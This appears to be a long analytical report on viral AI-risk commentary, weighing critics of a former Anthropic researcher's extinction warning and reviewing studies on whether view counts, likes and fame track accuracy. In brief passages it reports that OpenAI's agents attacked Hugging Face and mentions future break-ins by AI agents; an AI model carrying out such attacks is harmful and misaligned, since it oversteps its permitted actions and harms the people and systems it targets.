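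Jerry Kaplan has the longest experience in AI of these critics. He earned one of the field's first doctorates, at the University of Pennsylvania in 1979, and co-founded Teknowledge, a pioneer of expert systems, which follow rules drawn from human specialists. He now teaches at Stanford about AI's social and economic effects. In an interview titled *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he describes a public fear that AI systems will "come alive", realize that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" and wants the debate to focus on near and obvious risks, such as those to cybersecurity.

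Many people may fear that machines will come alive or resent their treatment, and Kaplan helps them by dismissing that fear. But Coxon didn't write about either possibility. Like Andreessen's toaster comparison, Kaplan's answer doesn't address whether a system without feelings could do great damage while pursuing a goal. Kaplan is more cautious about present systems than his verdict on the debate suggests. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, and he considers AI agents, which also worried Coxon, a different case.

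In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Karl Bode (2026), a longtime telecommunications and technology journalist, accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained "human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. Any outlet that made that claim was wrong, but Coxon didn't mention awareness in his thread, and neither did Hubinger in his reply. Bode thinks the hasty adoption of "undercooked AI" could kill people on a large scale, so he and Coxon both fear deaths from haste but disagree about how many there would be and how they would happen.

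Coxon's sixth post proposes agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban, and his seventh urges researchers at the companies to speak up. Forlini (2026) is therefore wrong to complain, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, that Coxon never answers the most essential question, which is what anyone is supposed to do. A better complaint would be that he gives no details, such as who would enforce a ban, how long it would last or why China would join it.

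### Objections to the person

Other critics attacked Coxon himself or the people he had worked with. Miranda Devine, a *New York Post* columnist with no background in AI research, mocked his short time at Anthropic. Tenbarge, an internet culture journalist, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked there for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)" and linked to a post by Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry.

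Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that he left two months before the six-month point when employees' shares begin to vest, or become their own. These figures are consistent, but they all come from him. paddo cites the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, as saying that Coxon joined in July 2026, and in the same passage says he was there for four months. Both can't be right, because July 1 was only ten weeks before he resigned. Four months is the best-supported figure, since he gave it on the record to a named reporter, but nobody has published a payroll document that would settle the matter.

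Coxon's time at OpenAI is less disputed. Marcus, who does not want to defend the thread's forecast, says that Coxon worked there on a technical team for more than two years and calls it "absurd" to describe him as an entry-level employee. Marcus also reports that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic, possibly because of an inaccurate AI-written profile, and that others called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

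Coxon wrote in his opening post that he spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". That is accurate as a total, but a hurried reader could easily think he was at Anthropic for much longer than he was. Four months, let alone six weeks, is not long to learn what a company's executives say in private. If his word were the only evidence about opinion at Anthropic, Devine would have found a real weakness. Once Hubinger and the others had confirmed his account, the length of his stay hardly mattered, and it never had any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

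Ball calls Coxon "a junior researcher", which is fairer than "entry-level". Coxon had worked on pretraining, so he had little expertise in the risks of AI. That is a good reason not to defer to his forecast, but it applies much less to Hubinger.

Coxon said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is correct if none of his shares had vested. But he told Mills that he still held equity in OpenAI. Its value could rise if talk of all-powerful AI excites investors, or fall if governments impose the ban he suggested. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares in the company, which supports his sincerity, although sincere people are often mistaken.

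It also makes him an awkward example for Tenbarge, who presents the thread as part of a campaign by billionaires. She says that apocalyptic announcements are a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation, and that they terrorize the public. Anxious readers flooded her with messages after she shared a skeptical thread. Companies can profit from a warning they did not arrange. But Coxon wrote that executives soften their language in public, and Amodei said that the industry had lied about the risks. If they are right, at least some companies have been hiding their fears rather than advertising them. Tenbarge has a stronger point when she notes that the AI is supposed to kill us by "unspecified means", which is also Marcus's objection.

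On September 24, the technology publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) repeated the claim on the forum Free Republic. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an accusation of lying. If the story is true, it would be a reason to trust Coxon less on matters where he is the only witness, and it would help explain why he appeared on so many television programs, but it would not change Hubinger's opinion of the risk.

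Zitron, Cal Newport and Adam Becker all used the word "cult" for the circle of people who believe that AI may end the world. Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, is best known for books about concentration and work. Becker trained as an astrophysicist and wrote a 2025 book attacking Silicon Valley's visions of the future. Both can follow a technical argument, but neither has made his career by testing advanced AI systems.

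Members of a cult believe what they profess, so a critic who calls AI researchers cultists agrees with Coxon that their fear is genuine. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fear is a sales pitch, unless cynical executives are exploiting sincere employees. Like Andreessen's version of it, the cult charge does raise doubt about whether the researchers judge independently. Coxon gave that doubt some support when he told Mills that his colleagues sometimes seemed to feel "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If loyalty to the group can distort their view of competitors, it could distort their view of extinction too, and finding out whether it has would require examining their reasons.

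Ball's most important criticism of the people involved, as opposed to their arguments, is that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Coxon's case for the danger rests largely on what insiders believe, so it is fair to ask whether they are good judges. Ball mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, who considers Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", also says things about AI and consciousness that make cognitive scientists despair. Ball also argues that the industry has taught the public to regard its leaders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Even if all this is right, it removes a reason to believe in the danger but is not evidence against it. One resignation can't show whether insiders or outsiders judge the risk better, because that requires comparing many people's opinions.

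### Matt Shumer's post

In February 2026, seven months before Coxon's thread, the AI founder and investor Matt Shumer published a long warning about AI and jobs that also went viral, with 50 million views in 72 hours. According to *Matt Shumer's Viral AI Post*, a hostile reply in a newsletter on AI literacy, Shumer compared the moment to the first weeks of Covid, when few people saw what was coming. He said he could now describe an app and leave the AI to build, test and improve it. He argued that other professions would soon change in the same way, because AI was getting better at almost every kind of mental work at once and was already helping to build its successors. He advised readers to spend an hour a day experimenting with AI.

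One objection in the reply is that programming is a special case. Code usually either works or fails, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from, and there are millions of documented examples. In law or accounting, the right answer is often a matter of judgment, and it may take an expert to notice a wrong one. Shumer's experience with apps is therefore weak evidence about lawyers. This is a good objection because it targets his generalization from programming to everything else.

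Other parts of the reply have held up less well. Its author doubted that chains of AI agents could manage long projects, because their errors would compound. OpenAI's agents managed one in July when they attacked Hugging Face, though the result was not reliable.

According to the reply, readers should also be "deeply skeptical" of any founder or investor who makes giant claims about AI, because such people are biased or losing touch with reality. This is an objection to Shumer as a person, and it would apply equally to Andreessen, who reached much calmer conclusions from a similar position.

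The critic rejects Shumer's reasoning but accepts much of his conclusion. He thinks that AI will probably collapse the economy within five years, that unemployment above 20 percent is a real risk, and that governments are doing almost nothing to prepare. If he is right, an unsound argument for a partly true conclusion received 50 million views.

### What a few viral cases can show

Andreessen's essay and Coxon's thread both reached enormous audiences, but they contradict each other about whether AI could wipe out humanity. At least one of them must be badly wrong about the main question, so a large audience doesn't prove that an argument is sound, whichever side it supports.

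This case is not enough to establish how often popular arguments are sound. These posts are famous because they went viral, and nobody has made a matching list of the warnings and reassurances that got little attention. Even two viral posts picked at random would be too few. If one of them were sound, that result would, by the usual statistical standard, be compatible with any share of sound posts from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

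## Studies that compare reach with accuracy

Researchers in other fields have compared attention with accuracy across hundreds of people and thousands of videos. They chose subjects where somebody can check the answer, such as climate science, medical advice, politics and baseball. They mostly found little relation between the two, and in some cases the worse material got more attention.

### Climate contrarians in the news

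Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, counted how often the media named 386 climate "contrarians" and 386 climate scientists. They defined contrarians as people who oppose the view, shared by nearly all climate scientists, that humans are warming the planet and that the effects are significant. The contrarians' names came from three lists: speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes this view; a 2015 report's lead authors, who also dispute it; and people with a profile on DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. The scientists were the most cited authors in a collection of about 200,000 research papers. They searched for all the names in about 100,000 news articles and blog posts, nearly all in English, from 2000 to October 2016.

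The result depended heavily on which people and outlets they included:

| Comparison | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published researchers in each group, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published researchers in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

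Contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles than the scientists overall, but had almost no lead in mainstream outlets such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. Among people who had published climate research, the contrarians led by about 5 percent (the paper gives it as 1 percent). When the comparison included only published researchers in mainstream outlets, the scientists led by 38 percent. The contrarians' advantage therefore came mostly from politicians, business people and other non-researchers who appeared on blogs and in smaller outlets.

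Even the scientists' 38 percent lead in the mainstream press is much smaller than their lead in standing among other researchers, as measured by citations. Other papers had cited the 224 scientists' work 992,206 times and the 224 contrarians' work 130,833 times, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Few people would want editors to allot interviews in proportion to citations, but the mainstream press evidently had only a weak preference for the people whom climate researchers rely on most.

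An article count is also a rough measure of reach, because it gives a blog post with ten readers the same weight as a newspaper story with a million. The 30 mainstream outlets supplied only 11 percent of the articles but probably a much larger share of the readers, so the contrarians may have appeared in more articles without reaching more people. The count also includes articles that named a contrarian only to dismiss him.

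Judith Curry, a climate scientist on the contrarian list, called the study "the worst paper I have ever seen published in a reputable journal". Curry (2019), in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'*, objects that the contrarian group mixes scientists with journalists and politicians, while the other group contains only scientists. She suggests that a fair counterpart to a contrarian politician would be someone like Al Gore or Greta Thunberg. She also rejects DeSmog as a judge of who is a contrarian because she considers it partisan. She gives the example of Scott Denning, who was on the list even though he accepts the mainstream view and had gone to a Heartland conference to defend it.

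Her objection to the mix of people is correct, and the researchers largely accept it. They first removed people's names from the figures in an *Author Correction* (2019). In an *Addendum* (2020), they called the difference in composition their most significant limitation. They also disclosed that eight people had qualified for both groups, some because of confusion between similar names, and that all eight were kept as contrarians. They wrote that it would be "tautological given our group selection criteria" to present the contrarians' greater visibility as a finding in itself. Many of the contrarians had qualified by speaking in public, whereas the scientists had qualified by being cited. The researchers say their finding is the mismatch between public visibility and prominence in citations.

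Comparing groups of equal size has a further problem. Suppose 100 articles each quote one contrarian and one scientist, and the journalists have 10 contrarians and 1,000 scientists to choose from. Each contrarian will appear in 10 articles on average, and each scientist in 0.1. This can happen simply because editors want one voice from each side, even if they don't prefer contrarians. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that this habit may explain part of the gap.

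The study is good evidence that people with little standing in a science can get as much publicity as its leading researchers. It can't show that being wrong attracts publicity, because the groups differed in many other ways.

### Health videos on YouTube

Medical videos allow a more direct comparison, since researchers can score each one and look up its view count. Osman, Mohamed and colleagues (2022), in *Is YouTube a reliable source of health-related information?*, reviewed 202 papers that had scored about 22,300 such videos in total. A typical paper covered a single topic, such as gallstones, and had two people, usually from among its own authors, score around 94 videos.

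About a third of the papers also compared quality with popularity. Of these, 23 found no correlation between quality and views, and 13 found that worse videos tended to have more views. Only 7 found a positive correlation between quality and views or likes. Osman and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat views and likes as signs of quality.

That advice is sound, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the tally. If quality and views were unrelated on every topic, and each of these 43 papers used the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance would produce about one negative result and one positive one, well below the thirteen and seven in the tally. The relationship probably varies by topic, although researchers may also be more eager to publish striking correlations than dull ones.

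Many of the 23 papers that found no relationship between quality and views probably had too few videos to detect a weak one. A study of 94 videos has only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15 or −0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The safest summary is that any link is usually weak, and that more views don't reliably indicate higher quality.

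*Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 studies of cancer videos and describes a "quality–popularity paradox". In one study of breast cancer videos, those from organizations had a median quality score of 3 out of 5 and a median of 163,454 views. Those from blogs had a median score of 2 and a median of 327,488 views, about twice as many. In another study, on radioactive iodine therapy, the best videos had the fewest views and the middling ones had the most. A correlation that measures a straight-line trend can easily miss a pattern like that.

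"Paradox" is a strong word for this evidence. The review cites eight of its 54 studies for the pattern but doesn't report how many others looked for it and found nothing. Zhang and colleagues urge caution because the studies used such different methods. They suggest that patients' stories are more moving than hospital lectures, but admit that this is speculation, since few of the studies measured how viewers felt. If they are right, viewers are choosing stories over lectures, and the lectures happen to be more reliable.

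Some studies, by contrast, have found a positive link between popularity and quality. In *YouTube Videos Provide Low-Quality Educational Content About the Anterolateral Ligament* (D'Ambrosi, Carrozzo and colleagues, 2024), two knee surgeons scored 94 videos about a knee ligament. Videos with more likes tended to score higher on two of the three quality scales, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.22. Likes had no link with the third scale, and views had no statistically significant link with any of the three.

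Even the modest correlation between likes and quality may be an effect of video length. Longer videos scored much higher on the first two scales, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.78, and they also drew more likes (0.33). When we use these figures to adjust for length, the correlations between likes and quality fall to about −0.11 and −0.06, which are indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Half the videos also had two likes or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about viral content.

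Quality in these studies is also not the same as accuracy. One common scale, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, gives points for naming authors, sources, sponsors and dates, so a video could get full marks and still be wrong about the disease. Another, DISCERN, was designed for written advice about choosing a treatment, so Zhang and colleagues warn that it can give a low score to an accurate video on another topic, such as risk factors. The scorers may not have been neutral either, since the two knee surgeons worked from a table of links and probably saw each video's view count while judging it.

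### Famous forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is usually cited for the claim that famous experts are less accurate. He spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, a typical question in *Expert Political Judgment* gave three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them, and Tetlock waited to see which one occurred.

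Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give totals of about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. Other accounts give about 82,000 predictions, probably because each question asked for three probabilities. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

Style of thinking made more difference to accuracy than credentials or politics. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea and are quick to call things certain or impossible, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and often use "however" to change direction. Foxes did slightly better than random guessing, and hedgehogs did worse than guessing.

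Tetlock (2006) reports in *Expert political judgment* that experts who thought in a balanced, on-the-other-hand way were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If we split the experts into a more prominent and a less prominent half, it would mean that roughly 59 percent of the prominent half were less balanced than the typical expert, compared with 41 percent of the other half. Many prominent experts would still be balanced thinkers.

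Tetlock also found a direct link between fame and overconfidence. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes him as writing that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues" who got little public attention. But overconfidence is only one kind of inaccuracy. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of things that happen 70 percent of the time is overconfident but still more useful than one who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything.

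Popular retellings often go further than this. According to one on Marquette University Law School's website, "the only consistent predictor was fame", with famous experts doing worse. That is hard to reconcile with Gardner and Tetlock's account, in which style of thinking was what mattered. Put more cautiously, the media favor a style of thinking associated with worse forecasts. Tetlock makes much the same point in *The problem with punditry*, where he writes that hedgehogs make more mistakes but "pile up more hits on Google".

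According to the same column, between 1985 and 2005 experts inclined to optimism gave an average probability of 65 percent to rosy ten-year scenarios, such as peace in the Middle East, and 15 percent of those scenarios came true. Pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones, such as the breakup of Canada, and 12 percent came true. The pessimists did slightly worse, but both groups were far too confident, which should worry both sides of the AI debate.

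Tetlock's correlations don't show why confident experts become prominent. He suggests that they are more quotable and may also seek attention more eagerly. Van Zant (2021) offers some support for the second explanation. In four experiments, people expressed more overconfidence when advising someone than when deciding privately, even after the recipients had punished them for it. Colvin (2006), a columnist at *Fortune*, instead argues in *Ditch the 'Experts'* that the media like overconfident experts because their readers and viewers do.

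In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) later tested that idea on sports fans. They gathered more than a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball play-offs and used software to extract 1.6 million predictions. They measured how confident each prediction sounded by the strength of its verb, so "destroy" counted as confident and "beat" did not. They then estimated how accuracy and confidence were related to an account's number of followers, controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often it posted.

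Among professional pundits, a perfect record was associated with about 3.5 percent more followers, and consistent confidence with almost 17 percent more. For amateurs, the figures were 7 percent and almost 20 percent. No producer decides whether to put amateurs on the air, so the preference for confidence seems to come at least partly from the public.

This partly confirms Tetlock's view. More confident accounts had much bigger followings, as he would expect, but more accurate accounts also had slightly bigger ones, so fame did not go with lower accuracy. Most of the accounts must have gained their followers before the play-offs began, so accuracy can help explain their followings only if the accounts had been similarly accurate before. Individual records were also short. The sports network ESPN got 41 percent of its 27 predictions right, which is within the normal range for someone tossing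 a coin.

### Why the results don't transfer easily to AI

In all these studies, the researchers could check the claims against a standard, such as surgeons' knowledge of the ligament or the results of the baseball games. No such standard exists for whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Petersen and colleagues used the consensus of climate scientists to define who was a contrarian, but a researcher who tried the same with AI would have to decide whether Hinton or LeCun was the contrarian, and that choice would largely determine the result.

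False claims may also gain more from novelty when a subject is settled than when it is open. Once nearly every doctor agrees about a treatment, a video that calls it a fraud is more novel than another video that explains it. In a dispute where eminent people disagree, both sides can make shocking claims and present themselves as rebels against a powerful establishment. A negative correlation between the quality of cancer videos and their views is therefore poor evidence that the more popular side of the AI debate is wrong.

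Tetlock's findings are closer to the subject because they concern predictions about society by people with reputations to protect. But his questions mostly had familiar answers, such as a party winning or losing an election, and an AI catastrophe would be something new. His results also give no reason to favor one side. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Andreessen's claim that technology "never will" destroy jobs both show the confidence typical of the forecasters he called hedgehogs. That is a reason to trust the stated confidence less, but not to believe the opposite, since a forecaster who is too sure that something will happen may still be right that it is likely.

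In fields where researchers can check the answers, large audiences have not reliably picked out the better material, which is a reason to doubt that they do so for arguments about AI. Anyone who cites a view count in favor of such an argument should have some evidence that AI is an exception. Critics who treat a huge audience as a sign of hype also need evidence, because the studies don't show that popular material is reliably worse.

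### How to test AI commentary

Researchers could test AI commentary much as Smith and Wooten tested sports predictions, if they stuck to claims that can be checked within a year or two. There are more such claims than one might expect from the argument about extinction. Cotra's forecast about hidden operations inside AI companies qualifies, as would forecasts about unemployment, new laws or the next break-in by an AI agent.

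The sample would have to include posts that hardly anyone saw, because drawing only from famous examples would repeat the problem with Andreessen's essay and Coxon's thread. Researchers could take all the English-language posts, columns and podcast episodes about AI risk from a given month and draw at random from those with large, medium and tiny audiences. People who didn't know the author or the view count would then pick out the checkable claims and write down, in advance, what would count as each one coming true. They would also count the claims that were too vague to check, since a commentator can avoid being wrong by never saying anything definite.

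The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. Few commentators state a probability, so the scorers would have to translate words such as "probably" into numbers by a fixed rule. They would also have to allow for difficulty, perhaps by comparing each forecast with the odds on a prediction market that day, because otherwise a commentator could get an excellent score by predicting only events that are almost certain.

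The simplest way to allow for fame is to compare each author's posts with one another. If Marcus's more accurate posts spread further than his less accurate ones, and the same is true of most authors, then reach is some evidence of accuracy, apart from the author's fame.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 190 independent observations, and for a correlation of 0.1 it would need about 780. Independent observations are hard to get because many forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. If it improves very quickly over the next two years, alarmed commentators may turn out to be right on dozens of questions for the same reason, and if progress stalls, the skeptics may. A thousand forecasts that all depend on the speed of progress amount to little more than one test. The questions would therefore have to cover many subjects, and the researchers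 would have to repeat the study over several years.

A quicker study could score statements about past events instead of forecasts. Hundreds of people wrote about the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's investigation provides a reasonable, if incomplete, record to check them against. Researchers could check whether each writer claimed that the agents had become conscious, or that they had done only what people asked, and then compare how far the accurate and inaccurate posts spread. A team could do this within a few months. The results would show how carefully commentators treat facts, but someone who describes the events of last July accurately can still be badly wrong about 2040.

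## Experiments on what view counts and likes do to readers

Viewers can see a video's view count before they play it, so the count could affect how they judge the argument. Communication researchers use the term "bandwagon heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that something many people like is probably good. The shortcut often works. For example, a traveler who follows the crowd off a train usually finds the exit. It is less reliable for arguments about AI, because views are not independent judgments, but people may use it anyway.

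If readers on a real platform trust a post with 10,000 likes more than a post with ten, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the number or the popular post is simply better. Experimenters therefore show everyone the same post and choose at random which readers see a high number and which see a low one. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in the number they saw. If several hundred people who saw the high number rate the post clearly higher than several hundred who saw the low one, the number is almost certainly the reason.

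### Do counts make a message more believable?

The most recent summary of such work, *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026), covers more than view and like counts. It combined the results of 18 experiments, with 14,188 participants in total. Some tested source cues, such as a label showing that an expert or an official body wrote the post. Others tested social cues, which show how other people have behaved or reacted. On average, adding a cue raised how credible participants found a message by *g* = 0.307.

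The effect size *g* is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a *g* of 0.307 is a difference of just under half a point. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the cue would rate the post higher than a random person who didn't about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the cue had no effect.

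Source cues had an average effect of 0.406 and social cues 0.185, which correspond to about 61 and 55 percent. But the figure for social cues is a poor estimate of the effect of likes. Of the eight experiments behind it, Cao and colleagues list one as a test of a bandwagon cue and another as a test of the ratio of likes to followers. The rest include tests of emotional cues and of how recently someone had updated a page.

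The results also varied a great deal. The researchers estimated that the true effect in a new experiment of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.65. Students responded about twice as strongly as other people, and recent experiments found smaller effects than older ones. None of the experiments reported blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who is in which group). A participant who notices a suspiciously prominent number may guess the experiment's purpose and give the expected answer. Cao and colleagues had to exclude 428 papers that lacked the necessary statistics, and those papers may have had different results.

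An earlier meta-analysis, *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, addresses likes and similar counts more directly. It combines 161 estimates from 41 studies, and the average effect on credibility is again positive but small. The effect was stronger when the source was not an expert. If that carries over to AI, a high count would raise the credibility of an investor who has never tested a model more than that of a researcher who tests them every day.

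Two newer experiments suggest that readers give more weight to other cues. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), participants found medical posts more credible when the sender's display name included a professional title. Adding a link to scientific support made no detectable difference, although the experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), headlines appeared with random numbers of likes, comments and shares, which influenced participants less than credibility feedback from an AI system did.

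### Likes, followers and retweets

Individual experiments on counts often contradict one another. Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content*, reviewed 25 studies, including these:

| What participants saw | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 150 likes on a health post | Facebook | No effect on the source's credibility, in two experiments |
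| Few or many likes on a brand's post | Facebook | More trust in the brand with many likes |
| 70, 7,000 or 70,000 followers | Twitter | Most trust at 7,000 |
| A celebrity with few or about 14.7 million followers | Twitter | More credibility with more followers |
| 40, 400 or 4,000 retweets | Twitter | Least trust at 4,000 |

Even the brand result is uncertain, because likes had no direct effect on trust once the researchers controlled for how heavily participants used Facebook. Jenkins and colleagues attribute the distrust of very popular posts to a "reverse bandwagon heuristic", in which people who like to think for themselves trust a post less because the crowd approves of it. Participants may also have found it odd that a government agency's notice had 4,000 retweets. Most of the 25 studies used students, and only three used YouTube.

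The effect of likes may also depend on the subject. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021) describes an experiment in which a high number of likes made both true and false headlines about health and science more credible, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Likes had no such effect on political headlines. Two other experiments in the same review found no effect of popularity, though each tested only one invented news story. AI risk is partly a scientific question and partly a political one, so it is hard to say which of these results applies.

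Hyunyi Cho, a communication scholar at Ohio State University, ran an experiment closer to online commentary because it used videos and view counts. According to Science 2.0, 819 Americans aged 18 to 35 watched two YouTube videos for or against vaping, with counts of roughly 10, 100, 100,000 or a million views. They then rated how the videos had affected their curiosity about e-cigarettes, their attitude toward them and their likelihood of using them. *People are persuaded by social media messages, not view numbers* (Grabmeier, 2021) reports that the counts had no direct effect on persuasion, which depended on whether viewers found the message truthful and believable. A high count could still have an indirect effect if it makes a message seem more truthful.

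Cho also warned against equating a video's popularity with the number of people it persuades, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows People Are Persuaded by Social Media Messages* (2021). Opinion polls would therefore be better evidence than a view count of whether a viral essay has converted millions of readers.

### Do counts help false news more than true news?

Counts affect what people share more consistently than what they believe. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, using Fakey, an online game that imitates a news feed. Over 19 months, about 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles. Half came from mainstream outlets and half from sites that fact-checkers and news organizations had flagged as unreliable. The game gave each article a random number of likes and shares, up to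 a million. Players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article, and they earned points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking unreliable ones.

The higher the count, the more often players liked or shared articles from unreliable sites (a correlation of 0.97) and the less often they fact-checked them (−0.97). For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 and −0.62. Avram and colleagues calculated the 0.97 correlation from averages for groups of articles with similar counts. It shows that sharing rose very steadily with the count, but it is little guide to how much sharing rose or how strongly the count influenced players. Overall, players still fact-checked unreliable articles more often than they shared them.

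Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *How many others have shared this?*, ran a smaller experiment with a better comparison. They showed 628 Americans a simulated feed of 120 posts, most of them news items, half true and half false. Some participants saw random numbers of likes and shares, while a control group saw no numbers. Participants were more likely to share a post when it showed more shares. The published regression implies that showing ten shares instead of none raised the chance that a participant would share a post from about 5.4 percent to about 7 percent. The effect was about the same for true and false news.

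Participants in the control group, who saw no counts, shared about 6.4 percent of the true items they saw and 5.4 percent of the false ones. Those who saw counts shared about 7.4 percent of the true items and 4.8 percent of the false ones. Surprisingly, the gap between the two rates was more than twice as large when counts were visible.

The counts were random, so they can't have helped anyone spot the false items. Epstein and colleagues suggest the counts made participants pay more attention to the posts. That is plausible, but they had expected the opposite result, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to redesign a website. Participants also only indicated what they would share and didn't send anything to real friends.

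The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, people shared an item more readily when it looked popular. Avram and colleagues showed counts to every participant, so they could compare high counts with low ones but could not test the effect of hiding them. The experiments disagree about whether a high count helps bad items more than good ones. Epstein and colleagues attribute this difference to the game Avram and colleagues used, which reminded players at every article that it might need fact-checking.

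The size of the numbers is another possible reason. A typical post in the 2022 feed had about 20 likes and one or two shares, whereas most articles in Fakey had a count above 100 and a few had more than 100,000. Fakey's players may also have used a high count as a hint about which articles would earn them points. Avram and colleagues classified articles by the reputation of the website, so some articles from unreliable sites may have been accurate.

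Neither result supports treating a popular item as more likely to be true. At best, a high count increased sharing of true and false news equally.

### How popularity feeds on itself

Even a slight tendency to follow the crowd can have large effects when each person's choice is added to the count the next person sees. In this process, which sociologists call cumulative advantage, whatever is already ahead gains more because it is ahead.

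Suppose two equally good essays have one share each, and every new reader shares one of them. The chance that a reader picks an essay equals its fraction of all the shares so far. If the first reader picks essay A, then A has two of the three shares, and the next reader has a two-thirds chance of picking it too. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, every possible split between the essays is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one ends up with at least three times as many shares as the other. If readers ignored the counts and tossed a coin, the split would be very close to even.

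For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero. This let the researchers compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs with similar audiences.

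In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the group without counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among participants who chose without counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

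Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. Social media feeds also tend to put popular posts where more people will see them, so they are probably closer to the second version.

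"Quality" in this experiment meant a song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. That is a reasonable definition for pop music, but for an essay it would measure how much the essay appeals to people who don't know it is popular, not whether its argument is sound. The experiment therefore shows that popularity is an unreliable guide even to what people would like if they couldn't see the counts.

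Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the downloads and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. The counts affected only the decision to listen. If essays work the same way, a high view count brings in more readers but doesn't change what they think after reading. That would fit Cho's result with the vaping videos.

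In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a possible explanation, in which some people resist the crowd and choose what they think is best, their choices encourage others to do the same, and the better option gradually catches up. An argument could recover in this way only if enough readers can tell that it is better, which is much harder for a forecast about AI than for a song.

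### One planted vote

The music experiment took place on a website built for the purpose. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested something similar on a real news site where users vote comments up or down, much as on Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one extra up-vote, one down-vote or no added vote.

A single planted up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up. For example, if 5 in every 100 readers would normally have voted it up, between 6 and 7 would after the planted vote. Comments with a planted up-vote ended with scores about 25 percent higher on average.

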